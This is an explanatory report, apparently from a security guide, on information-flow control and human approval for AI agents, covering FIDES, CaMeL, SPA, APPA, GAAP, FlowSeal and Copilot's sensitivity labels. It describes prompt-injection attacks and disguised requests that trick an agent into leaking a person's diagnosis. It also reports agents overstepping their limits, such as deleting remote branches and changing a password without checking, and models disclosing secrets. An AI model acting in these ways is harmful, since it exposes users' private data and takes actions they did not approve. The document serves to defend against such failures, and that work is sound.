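The two walls also differ in how long they last. Brewer and Nash insist that theirs must apply to the person, not the program, because an analyst could otherwise open one company's files in one program and its competitor's in another. A per-session limit leaves the same gap, because a user can open the second set of files in a new session. This matters little for the GitHub attack, which depended on hostile text and private code being in the same context window. A new session starts with neither, as long as the agent has saved nothing. The owner was also entitled to read all of the repositories.

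A per-session limit works much less well against compilation. Suppose a company puts its list of names and its list of salaries in one conflict class, so that no session can open both. An employee could still ask the assistant for the names in one session and the salaries in the next, and then match them up. To prevent this, the software would have to record what the assistant had told each person and check that record at the start of every new session.

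## How can an agent use secret data without restricting everything it does next?

The personnel file restricts the assistant's later work because its text enters the context window of the model that chooses each action. Often that model doesn't need the text. To forward a document, for example, it only has to identify the document and the recipient. FIDES, the flow-control agent that Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, therefore stores restricted text outside the context window and gives the model only a name for it.

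### Working with text the model cannot see

FIDES builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the work and calls the tools but does not read untrusted text. A second, isolated model reads that text but has no tools, so an injection in the text cannot make it call any. FIDES adds labels, which let the software hide only the data that would restrict the context window.

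Suppose the assistant retrieves the personnel file for one task, and a member of the team then asks it to email a client a summary of the advisory. The context window starts out trusted and public. FIDES would handle the session like this:

1. The assistant retrieves the personnel file. Adding the text to the context window would restrict the window to Ana and Ben, so the software stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only a name, such as #file.
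2. The assistant fetches the advisory. Anyone may read it, but it is untrusted, so the software stores it as #page. If a tool returns a mixture, such as an email with a trusted date and an untrusted body, the software can hide the body and leave the date visible.
3. The planning model asks the isolated model to summarise #page. The summary becomes another variable, #summary, which is public and untrusted like the advisory.
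4. The planning model calls the email tool with the client's address and #summary. The software fills in the text, then checks the labels on the call and on each argument.

The decision to send the email and the client's address both come from a trusted context, so no injection can have influenced them. The body is untrusted, but the policy can allow untrusted text in an email's body while forbidding it in the address. The body is also public, so the client may read it and the email is sent. If the planning model had put #file in the body by mistake, the file's text would have kept its own label, and a rule that checks whether recipients are allowed to read the text would have blocked the call.

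An instruction planted in the advisory could still make the isolated model write an empty or false summary, which the assistant would then send to the client. The team could also require the email body to be trusted, but then the assistant could never email a summary of a web page.

### Releasing a yes or a no

Sometimes the planning model has to learn something about the hidden text, such as when the user asks the assistant to email the client only if the advisory describes the flaw as critical. FIDES lets the planning model open a variable, but the context window then takes on the variable's label, and the usual restrictions apply.

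A less costly option is to ask the isolated model a question and fix the type of its answer in advance, for example to yes or no. Constrained decoding enforces the type by letting the model generate only tokens that fit the required format. FIDES then adds the type to the answer's label. It orders the types by how much information they can carry:

yes or no → one of a fixed list → free text

A policy could let the assistant send an email after reading an untrusted yes-or-no answer, but not after reading untrusted free text, which can contain an instruction or an attacker's address. Someone who controls the advisory can still make the answer wrong, but this can only trigger or prevent an email the user has already described.

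A policy based on output types still has to account for the stakes of the action, because a wrong answer does more harm when the action is more serious. For example, a user might ask the assistant to delete an account if a web page reports it as compromised. An attacker then only needs to change a "no" to a "yes" to get the account deleted.

Output types are a weaker protection for secrets. A policy could declassify yes-or-no answers about the personnel file, which means deliberately lowering their confidentiality label with authorisation, because each answer reveals so little. But a single yes-or-no answer, such as whether a particular employee is leaving, may be the most sensitive thing in the file. Twenty such answers together can distinguish more than a million values, which is enough to work out a salary exactly. Under Costa and colleagues' definition, combining two yes-or-no answers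 gives another yes-or-no label, so the label does not record how many questions the agent has asked.

### What FIDES guarantees, and what it costs

FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the data that the tools can reach, with the same public parts but different secrets. Let g be the combined effect of the tool calls that the agent makes when it starts from d₁. Writing ≈ for "has the same public parts as", explicit secrecy requires that

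if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

The guarantee is that the same calls would have produced the same public results whatever the secrets were. It does not cover what an observer could learn from the choice or order of the calls, as with the name missing from next year's rota. Nor does it cover clues such as the timing of calls and the size of network packets.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either, after the researchers corrected some cases the benchmark had misjudged. So the checks stopped the attacks, and hiding data mainly helped the agent finish its work despite the checks. The table shows the percentage of harmless tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o.

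| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

With checks on, FIDES completed an average of 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent. The basic agent did better on travel tasks because the policies let many travel tools run in an untrusted context, so hiding data had little benefit there. With OpenAI's o1, which was better at using the variables, FIDES's average lead grew to 16 points. With checks off, FIDES trailed the basic agent by 6.3 points with o1 and by 23.7 with GPT-4o, so how much hiding data reduces task completion depends heavily on the model.

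Some of the failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy exists to prevent. One apparent success was more worrying. A user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The software had hidden the transactions' descriptions, and the agent changed the password because one amount was large, without looking at what the payment was for.

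In the tests, FIDES hid data only when it was untrusted, never because it was secret, and it did not use constrained decoding, which most AgentDojo tasks don't require. The security team can therefore learn little from the results about how well FIDES would handle the personnel file or how safely it could release a yes-or-no answer.

### Writing the whole plan first

CaMeL, the system from Google and ETH Zurich, also separates a planning model from an isolated one, but its planning model writes a complete program before any tool runs. The program can pass on what the tools return, but the planning model never sees it. Each value has a tag that records where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy that checks the tags. (CaMeL's developers call the tags "capabilities", but they describe data, unlike the tokens that Dennis and Van Horn proposed.)

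This protects the plan from injections as long as the user's request is trustworthy. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) points out that CaMeL's other guarantees depend on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. CaMeL also struggles when the next step depends on what a tool returns. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites a result of 0% for CaMeL on the open-ended tasks in AgentDyn. Its own tests ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-5 because CaMeL did much worse with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

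SPA, which Girrens and Wang built, checks the labels throughout a plan before running any of it. Its planning model writes the plan in a small language with six kinds of step, so that software can trace what each step depends on. A step that runs only when a condition holds also takes on the condition's label. SPA would therefore reject a plan that adds names to the public rota depending on the contents of the personnel file, although explicit secrecy would allow it. SPA can rule out this kind of leak because the planning model is not allowed to revise the plan once it starts running.

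SPA also carries labels from one request to the next. Suppose an agent saves the details of an emailed invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user tells it to pay. When the model plans the payment, it sees a description of the saved invoice but not its contents, so an instruction hidden in the invoice cannot change the plan. The account number is still labelled untrusted, so a payment tool that requires trusted input will refuse it, even if the invoice is genuine.

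With SPA's flow checks on, none of 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with four when the checks were off. But the checks also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. They added very little security on this benchmark because the fixed plan already stopped nearly all the attacks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used is a weak test of delayed injections, where the checks might matter more.

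Part of the loss comes from holding all of a tool's inputs to the same trust requirement. SPA rejects a call if any argument falls below it. If the email tool required trusted input, SPA would block the client's summary, whereas FIDES can require a trusted address and accept an untrusted body. SPA also never relaxes a label based on an answer's type, so its isolated model's output is always as restricted as its input.

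A program can respond to what it reads and still follow fixed rules. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) have the agent write programs in Haskell, a language whose type checker can reject a program before it runs. In one example, the developer defines the types so that an agent can add an entry to a bibliography only if the entry came from a particular database. The program may call the model again with what it has found, and any program the model then writes must obey the same rules or stricter ones. Zhou and colleagues report that their system completes more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL.

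### Leaving out what the answer did not need

The other way to keep labels low is to let the model read everything, then work out which documents it needed. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) first run the model on all the documents. They then measure how likely it would be to give the same answer from only the less restricted ones. If the answer is nearly as likely, they run the model again on those documents alone and return the new answer with those documents' lower label.

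Suppose the assistant has read the advisory, the partner's report and the personnel file, and writes a summary of the advisory. Under the usual rule, only Ana and Ben could receive the summary. The software would find that the model could have written much the same summary from the advisory alone, and would have it write a new one using only the advisory. Anyone could receive the new version. If the partner's report had led the model to put the third flaw first, the second run would remove that influence because its input would not include the report.

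Because the software generates the answer again without the dropped documents, wrongly dropping one makes the answer worse but leaves nothing from that document in it. This protection depends on the original labels being correct, and it has a small gap. The software chooses which documents to drop by looking at an answer that all of them influenced, so whether the label falls could hint at whether a secret document affected that answer.

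Siddiqui and colleagues wrote 40 conversations between a user and an agent, half of which allowed a less restrictive label, and report that their method improved the label more than 85% of the time. It did less well on longer text. In tests on pairs of news articles, it improved 57% of the labels that could be improved when it used a small Llama 2 model, and 39% when it used a larger one. The number of extra runs depends on the number of possible labels, so it is small when data is only trusted or untrusted but could become very large when every document has a different set of permitted readers.

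The method doesn't help when the answer needs the restricted document. For example, a summary of the advisory will always depend on an untrusted web page, no matter how many other documents the software removes.

### Counting the approvals saved

An agent that fails a policy check can ask a person for approval instead of giving up. Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons of flow control with ordinary agents are unfair because they typically count a task as failed if the flow-control agent would have needed approval, while letting the ordinary agent act freely. In practice, many products ask a person to approve every consequential action.

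Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures. For a run τ of the agent, let v(τ) be the number of tool calls that fail a policy check and so need approval. The first measure, human-in-the-loop load, is the sum of v(τ) over the tasks that the agent completes. The second is the share of tasks that it completes with at most k approvals:

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k) ÷ (number of tasks)

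TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes with no approvals. An agent that scores well at large k but poorly at k = 0 is capable but needs a lot of supervision.

Prudentia is a version of FIDES that tells the planning model about the labels and policies, so it can avoid steps that would fail a check. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why it needs to and which calls it expects to make next. It can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which means vouching for the data so that the software relabels it as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. The user then has to notice any planted instruction while reading the email, because the resulting actions will pass the check.

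These are the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals needed across completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with flow control | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a set of browser tasks with planted injections, Prudentia needed no approvals. Those tasks only involve posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never has to read the untrusted text.

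Kolluri and colleagues ran the tasks without attacks or real users, counted the calls that failed a check, and assumed that a person would have approved each one. They also counted every approval equally, although reading a long email before endorsing it may take more effort than confirming one message.

Flow control reduces the need only for approvals that guard against attacks. Kolluri and colleagues point out that it cannot detect when a model misunderstands its user. For example, when Anthropic's coding agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, a check for untrusted influence could have found nothing wrong. A company that stopped asking for approval whenever the labels passed such a check would miss mistakes like this.

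### When the task is to share a secret

Suppose an employee applies for a mortgage, and Ben asks the assistant to confirm the employee's salary to the lender. The lender is not in the personnel file's reader set, so strict flow control blocks the email. Hiding the file in a variable doesn't help, because the task requires sending part of it. If the file were left out, the assistant wouldn't have the salary to confirm.

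The main objection to strict flow control is that reading secret data restricts everything an agent does next, and tasks that need such data are common. Stanley and colleagues describe an agent that has to give an airline its user's date of birth to check them in for a flight. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary label tracking leaves an agent stuck once it has read restricted data. They prove that, in their model, reading more documents can't unblock an email whose recipient isn't allowed to see it, because each new document can only make the label stricter. Something other than the agent therefore has to authorise the release.

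Kolluri and colleagues considered letting Prudentia ask the user to declassify data, as it does for endorsement, but decided against it. Whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, so they prefer to have a person approve the specific call. For example, Ben may want the lender to have the salary but not the rest of the file.

GAAP, the system that Stanley and colleagues built, asks the user who may receive each piece of private data and stores the answer. If the user lets an airline have their date of birth, GAAP won't ask again unless the permission was for one use only. GAAP also logs what it has disclosed, so if the agent later forwards the airline's confirmation to a friend, it can warn that the confirmation may contain the passport number the user gave the airline.

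GAAP trusts neither the models nor the user's prompt. It treats the model provider as another outside party, so the agent needs permission before a model can read private data. Software that the user controls looks up the private values, inserts them into tool calls, and tracks what the choice of calls could reveal. GAAP protects only confidentiality, so a prompt injection could still make the agent delete an account.

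In tests of seven attacks on 20 tasks, GAAP prevented every disclosure. Two defences that relied on models to judge or write policies each let five of the seven attacks succeed at least once. GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an unprotected agent and 10% fewer on AgentDyn, though these tests assumed that the user approved every disclosure. Running both benchmarks cost $80.78 with GAAP and $28.25 with the unprotected agent, and an average task took 188 seconds instead of 28. Saved permissions reduced the number of questions from 3.8 to 1.5 per task.

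A saved permission covers a type of data and a recipient but not a purpose. If Ben allowed the lender to receive the employee's salary, the permission would still apply months later, when the lender might have no reason to ask. APPA, from Kravchenko and colleagues, instead lets a person or an approved program authorise one exact call. The authorisation expires when the call runs and leaves the label on the data unchanged. APPA can also release a cleaned copy of a document, such as one that an approved program has reduced to just the salary.

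For tasks that don't need a release, APPA can read restricted material in a temporary branch of the conversation. The branch starts with a copy of the conversation and its label. Before the branch reads anything new, the main agent fixes the format of the result, for instance a ticket number and one of four severity levels. The software later discards the branch's text, so an injection in it never reaches the main agent. Kravchenko and colleagues emphasise that checking the format doesn't declassify anything by itself. Whoever deploys the system must decide whether a severity level from an untrusted page counts as trusted, and who may see it.

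None of the attacks in 1,320 test runs succeeded against APPA. On a set of long office tasks, it completed 87–91%, while two versions of FIDES completed 36–46% and let 26–35% of attacks through. Kravchenko and colleagues configured both FIDES versions themselves, and acknowledge that the policies lacked several rules the tasks tested, such as the exact recipients allowed. The gap therefore reflects the missing rules more than FIDES itself. They tested their argument more fairly by removing parts of APPA. Without temporary branches, its task success rate with GPT-5.6 Luna fell to 56.5%, and without suggestions for how to fix a blocked call, it fell to 35.0%. No attack succeeded in either case, so these features helped APPA complete tasks rather than block attacks.

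### What has shipped, and who writes the rules

Developers can already use parts of FIDES. Microsoft's developer post *Information-flow control* describes a security module in the Python version of the company's Agent Framework. The module hides untrusted results in variables, provides an isolated model to query them, and either blocks a call that breaks a policy or asks a person whether to allow it. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, has an experimental flow-control setting, but it covers only some tools from GitHub's own MCP server. Microsoft lists constrained decoding among its future directions, so releasing data by output type is still mostly a proposal.

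Someone has to supply the labels and policies. GitHub's server can now label results from public repositories as public and untrusted, and results from private ones as private and trusted. The "trusted" label would be wrong for a private repository where customers report bugs, since a customer could plant an injection there. Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels for servers that don't supply them. For each tool, a developer must describe the structure of its results, write a function that works out their labels, and write a policy or choose a built-in one.

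Developers can avoid some of this work by using the descriptions many tools already have. A gateway could treat results from any tool that reaches the open internet as untrusted, and results from any tool that requires a login as private. These defaults are cautious but crude, and like SAMOS's two levels, they could not distinguish the partner's report from the personnel file.

The policies must also protect data that is trusted but secret. Microsoft's example policy for posting a message to a Teams channel allows the call if it came from a trusted context. Otherwise, it checks whether every member of the channel may read the message, and requires the user's approval if some may not. The personnel file is trusted, so an assistant that had read only the file and the user's request could post the file's contents to any channel without approval. To prevent that, the security team would have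 to require the check on readers in every case, and accept that Ben must approve the email to the lender.

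## Who assigns the labels, and how often are they wrong or ignored?

Every check on where data may go depends on correct labels. If someone labels the personnel file as readable by all staff, flow-control software will let the assistant email it to any colleague. A label can come from the document's author, the folder or site that holds it, a program that scans it, or the agent that reads it.

### Where labels come from

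Authors usually know best what is in a document, but they may have little reason to label it carefully. US rules tell officials to choose the lower classification level when in doubt, but people who work with classified material have long said that officials tend to choose the higher one. In 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that about half of classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three quarters of the classified material he had read shouldn't have been classified. Both figures are impressions, not audit results. Officials probably overclassify because they can get into trouble for a leak but rarely for too much caution.

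EPC Group, a consultancy that has audited labels at more than 700 Microsoft customers, reports that these customers typically finish setting up the labels but barely enforce them. EPC Group sells these audits, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

Software can also take a label from a document's location, as GitHub's server does when it treats everything in a private repository as private. Authors don't have to do anything, but the label reproduces any mistakes in the location's permissions. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes how employees can often open far more than anyone intended, through company-wide sites, public links and groups that nobody has reviewed in years. These files used to stay fairly private because searching for them took effort, but an agent can search them all in seconds. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells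 security software for agents, told John that Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had it. If the personnel file were on a site open to all staff, a label copied from the site's permissions would list all staff as readers.

Automatic classifiers can cover documents that nobody has labelled. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), Microsoft plans to exclude files and emails from its Copilot Cowork agent's answers if its software has already classified them as sensitive, even if they have no label. Microsoft expects to release this in January 2027.

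In *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a language model sorted invented workplace information into what a task required and what the recipient shouldn't see, and human annotators agreed with its labels 82.5–95.0% of the time. Real documents would probably be harder to label, because the researchers had a model rewrite any item whose category was unclear. Even at 95% agreement, a person would dispute 5,000 labels in a store of 100,000 files.

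### How Microsoft 365 Copilot uses labels

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can use a company file only if the user has permission to view it. A label can restrict Copilot further by encrypting the file and giving each person specific rights, such as VIEW (the right to open the file) and EXTRACT (the right to copy its text). If a user has VIEW but not EXTRACT, Copilot won't summarise the file but can link to it.

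A company can also write a data-loss-prevention rule that stops Copilot from summarising anything with a particular label, even if the user is allowed to copy the text. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that such rules would cover Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever a company stores them. By July, Microsoft (2026) had marked the change as launched.

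These controls have gaps that matter to the security team:

- Copilot recognises labels only from the user's own organisation, so it would ignore a Microsoft label that the partner had put on its report.
- A label on a site or team doesn't pass to the items inside it. If Copilot summarises messages from a team marked Confidential, the summary doesn't show that label.
- Copilot doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats.
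- A related product, Channel Agent, checks the permissions of the person who asks a question but not those of everyone else in the channel. It could answer Ana with details from the personnel file in front of colleagues who can't open it.

When Copilot creates a document from labelled sources, the document takes the label with the highest priority, a number that the company's administrators set. This label replaces a lower-priority one even if a person chose it by hand. Kusenberg (2026) reports in *Copilot Created the Document* that Copilot in Word has worked this way since early 2024, but that files generated by Microsoft 365 Copilot have inherited labels automatically only since July 2026.

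When a document draws on files with different labels, Copilot gives it only the highest-priority label, which isn't always the same as the join (a label that enforces the restrictions of both). For example, if personnel files and legal files have separate lists of readers, a document that draws on both should be open only to people on both lists. With just one of the labels, people who may read only one of the sources could open it.

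Inherited labels can also be too strict. Kusenberg asked Copilot for a report on an imaginary company acquisition, using only invented data from a conversation marked Highly Confidential. The report contained no secrets, but Copilot marked it Highly Confidential too because it carried over the conversation's label without rechecking the content.

### When Copilot ignored the labels

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails that companies had labelled confidential and had told it not to use. Customers reported the fault on 21 January, Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, and by 10 February it was rolling out a fix, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In the advisory, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Office 365 IT Pros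 didn't know whether the error had always existed or came from a recent change.

Other folders appear to have been unaffected. However, TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages often contain the emails they reply to, so Copilot presumably read some incoming mail as well.

ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That limits the harm, since the users had written the messages themselves. The spokesperson also said Microsoft's data protection policies "remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with the advisory, because the data-loss rules companies had written to keep Copilot away from these emails didn't work. The fault also occurred before generated files inherited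 labels, so a user could have turned a confidential email into an unlabelled report without noticing.

The labels were correct, but the software that should have checked them failed. A company that audited only its labels would have missed the failure.

### Why one label is not enough

Enforcing a correct label can still lead to the wrong decision, because the same information may be fine to share in one situation but not in another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed this idea in 2004 under the name contextual integrity. It judges a flow of information by five things: who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as consent, a duty of confidence or a particular purpose.

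A reader set captures only part of this. It can let the mortgage lender see an employee's salary and hide it from a recruiter. But like GAAP's saved permissions, it doesn't record a purpose, so it would still allow the email if the lender wanted to use the salary to sell insurance.

LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) describes a harder case from CI-Work, in which an agent negotiates the renewal of a software contract. The agent needs to tell the vendor how much the company uses the software, and may mention competitors' prices. But the agent shouldn't reveal the company's negotiating tactics, its contingency budget, or a planned acquisition that would increase the number of licences it needs. All of this could reasonably be labelled Confidential, so a rule based only on the label would either block everything and stop the negotiation, or release everything to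 the vendor and ruin the company's position.

If a company tried to solve this with a separate label for each kind of recipient and purpose, it would soon have too many for people to use. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, cites Microsoft guidance that labels become noticeably less effective when users have more than five main ones to choose from.

### Can a model judge for itself?

The alternative is to let the agent decide what is appropriate to share. Fu and colleagues tested this with 125 simulated office tasks, divided equally among messages to superiors, staff, peers, other parts of the organisation and outsiders. In the standard version, each task had four pieces of information the recipient needed and four the recipient shouldn't get. A second model simulated the email, chat and calendar tools, and could place a sensitive detail in ordinary material, such as a meeting transcript.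 The agent had to find the information and write the message, and a judging model checked which pieces it had disclosed. Its findings matched people's judgments 83–91% of the time.

These are the averages for six of the nine models:

| Model | Sensitive items disclosed | Tasks with at least one disclosure | Needed items included |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 21.3% | 76.9% |
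| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 14.6% | 31.1% | 96.2% |
| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the least, but it also left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. The models that included more of the needed information tended to disclose more secrets. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, so current models may do better.

The models generally disclosed sensitive information less often to outsiders than to colleagues. GPT-5 did so in 17% of messages to outsiders and 42% of messages to peers. For the security team, messages to colleagues are therefore a bigger worry than messages to clients. An agent may withhold the personnel file from a client but include a detail from it in a message to someone on Ana's team.

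Ordinary requests to be thorough increased GPT-5's disclosures, and listing the sources it should use nearly doubled the share of tasks with a disclosure. Its messages also left out more of what the recipient needed.

Larger versions of GPT-4.1 disclosed more than smaller ones, apparently because the smaller models overlooked details buried in long text. In an earlier test that used short facts, larger models made fewer such mistakes, so the effect of size seems to depend on the task. More reasoning helped GPT-5 only slightly. Telling it to consider the sender, the recipient and each piece of information reduced the share of tasks with a disclosure from 27.8% to 22.1%, but also reduced the share of needed information it included from 93.0% to 84.9%.

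Wenjie Fu told LeadDev that companies "cannot just trust the model itself" and need software that determines what information an agent can show to whom. Fu and colleagues suggest filtering documents by the recipient's role before the model reads them, but they left testing this to future research. Someone would still have to decide which roles may receive which information.

### Moving the decision outside the conversation

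CI-Work had no attackers, but *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies requesters who try to trick the agent. Their attacks disguise disclosure as routine work instead of using prompt injection.

In their main example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's ex-wife, Emily, wants it. The agent has instructions to check who is asking and to get Mark's consent before sharing anything. Emily tries three approaches:

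- She creates a shared page about Mark and asks Jane to fill in a section with her professional notes.
- She lists true and false statements about Mark's health and asks Jane to delete the errors. The statements that remain must be true.
- She emails Jane to reply only with the word "completed", while a shared page asks for the details.

The agent often failed to recognise these as requests for private information, so it didn't ask for consent. The deletion trick worked best. Like the name missing from the public rota, it reveals a secret through the agent's actions, without the agent writing anything sensitive.

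Shim and colleagues then built FlowSeal, which decides what to protect instead of leaving that to the agent. Before work begins, the software registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people who may receive it. These labels can come from existing information, such as document access lists, or from the owner. FlowSeal then tracks which records the agent reads and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It lets messages through to approved recipients and blocks those to blacklisted ones. For anyone else, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the protected records and returns SAFE or BLOCKED. That model never sees Emily's conversation with the agent, so claims made there about teamwork can't sway it.

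The table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked when DeepSeek-V3.2 ran the agent.

| Attack | Consent instructions only | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting errors | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Split between email and page | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal still relies on a separate model's judgement, but that model only has to decide whether a message reveals anything from particular records, not whether sharing them would be appropriate. Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless this model makes a mistake. The model has the most trouble with paraphrase, and it sometimes blocks a harmless message that mentions a record by name. The proof also assumes that the labels are correct. In the tests, the benchmark had already identified the sensitive records, so the low leak rates don't show what would happen if nobody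 had registered Mark's diagnosis.

### Too high or too low?

Shim and colleagues also replaced FlowSeal's checking model with fixed answers, which roughly indicates the effects of extreme labelling. When the software treated every message to an unknown recipient as unsafe, 1.3% of sensitive items leaked in the shared-page attack, but the agent completed none of its harmless tasks, partly because the data owners in the test ignored every request for permission. When the software treated every message as safe, the agent completed 79.4% of the tasks and 24.9% of the items leaked. With the working checker, the agent completed 72.4% of the tasks and 0.5% of the items leaked.

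Even a working checker can prevent sharing that the data's owner would allow. In another test, the owners agreed to share their records whenever the agent asked, but the records reached the recipient in only 32.7% of cases with FlowSeal, compared with 61–86% with four other defences. Shim and colleagues attribute the lower rate mainly to the agent asking for consent less often.

A simple calculation shows why cautious labels are nevertheless attractive. Let p be the probability that a document is sensitive, L the expected loss from giving a sensitive document a low label, and C the cost of restricting a harmless one. A high label is the cheaper choice when

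pL > (1 − p)C

If L is 99 times C, a high label is worthwhile whenever p is above 1%. By this reasoning, a company should label nearly everything as sensitive.

But C grows as high labels spread. Each one can carry over to every document that Copilot derives from the original, and adds to the exceptions that someone has to approve. A strict label can also disable other safeguards. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) describes a setting that stops Office from sending a labelled document's content to connected online services, including Copilot. It also turns off suggested replies, text predictions and, in the older version of Outlook, a check that warns users before they break a data-loss rule.

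A label that is too high is also easier to discover, because someone who can't send a harmless document is likely to complain, and the document's owner can then lower the label. A label that is too low inconveniences no one, so it may go unnoticed until the document leaks. Defaults can reflect this difference without being equally strict everywhere. The security team could restrict every new file in the personnel folder, where p is close to 1, and leave its folder of public advisories unrestricted.

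## When should a person approve an agent's action?

When the security team labels data cautiously, someone has to decide when to allow exceptions. If the team restricts everything in the personnel folder, for example, Ben has to approve the email that confirms an employee's salary to a mortgage lender. Flow control reduces these requests but doesn't eliminate them. Each one takes someone's time, and people who see too many stop reading them, so the team has to choose which actions should require approval.

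### What makes an action high-stakes

The stakes of an action depend on:

- how much harm it could do
- whether anyone can undo it, and at what cost
- how many people it affects, including people who never asked for the agent's help
- whether its effects leave the organisation

Anthropic graded its coding agent's actions on a scale from 0 to 10 that combined size and reversibility. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The rules for its automatic checks also cover the other two factors. Anthropic says they block the agent from sending internal data outside and from changing shared resources or jobs it didn't create.

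An agent can harm people other than its user. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. They recommend putting checkpoints before actions that are consequential, hard to reverse or likely to affect people other than the user. A request for approval that appears after a payment has gone through is too late to prevent it. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that only six clearly showed where the checkpoints were, while 40 clearly showed how the agent used its tools. Some developers may have checkpoints that they don't describe in public.

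Effects outside the organisation are usually hard to undo. The team can't recall an email from the client's inbox, though one that summarises a public advisory will do little harm. Deleting an account affects only the company, and an administrator may be able to reverse it, but the account's owner can't work in the meantime.

### A rule for asking

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it is, c the chance that the reviewer catches it, and K the cost of asking. A simple rule is to ask when

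p × L × c > K

L includes harm to everyone affected. If someone can reverse the action, L includes only what it takes to reverse it and any damage in the meantime. The rule includes c because an approval request prevents no harm if the reviewer approves a harmful action.

Experiments can provide rough estimates of both c and K. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had written their own rules spent about nine seconds on each request that their rules required them to review. At $60 an hour, that time would cost 15 cents. A real interruption also breaks the reviewer's concentration and holds up the agent, so suppose K is $1.

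Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

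The table applies the rule to the security team's assistant. The chances of harm and the losses are invented, but the last three columns use the catch rates from Anthropic's test.

| Action | Chance of harm | Loss | Value of asking if c = 5% | If c = 13.6% | If c = 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email the client a summary, having read only the advisory | 0.1% | $500 | $0.03 | $0.07 | $0.45 |
| Send the same email, having also read the partner's report | 0.1% | $50,000 | $2.50 | $6.80 | $44.50 |
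| Delete an account that an administrator can restore | 1% | $200 | $0.10 | $0.27 | $1.78 |
| Delete an account permanently | 1% | $20,000 | $10.00 | $27.20 | $178.00 |

If the assistant has read only the advisory, asking a person to approve the summary email isn't worth $1, even if the reviewer is excellent. Asking becomes worthwhile once the partner's report is in the context window, because the email could then leak the report. For account deletions, whether to ask depends mostly on whether someone can restore the account. If so, asking is worthwhile only if the reviewer is very attentive.

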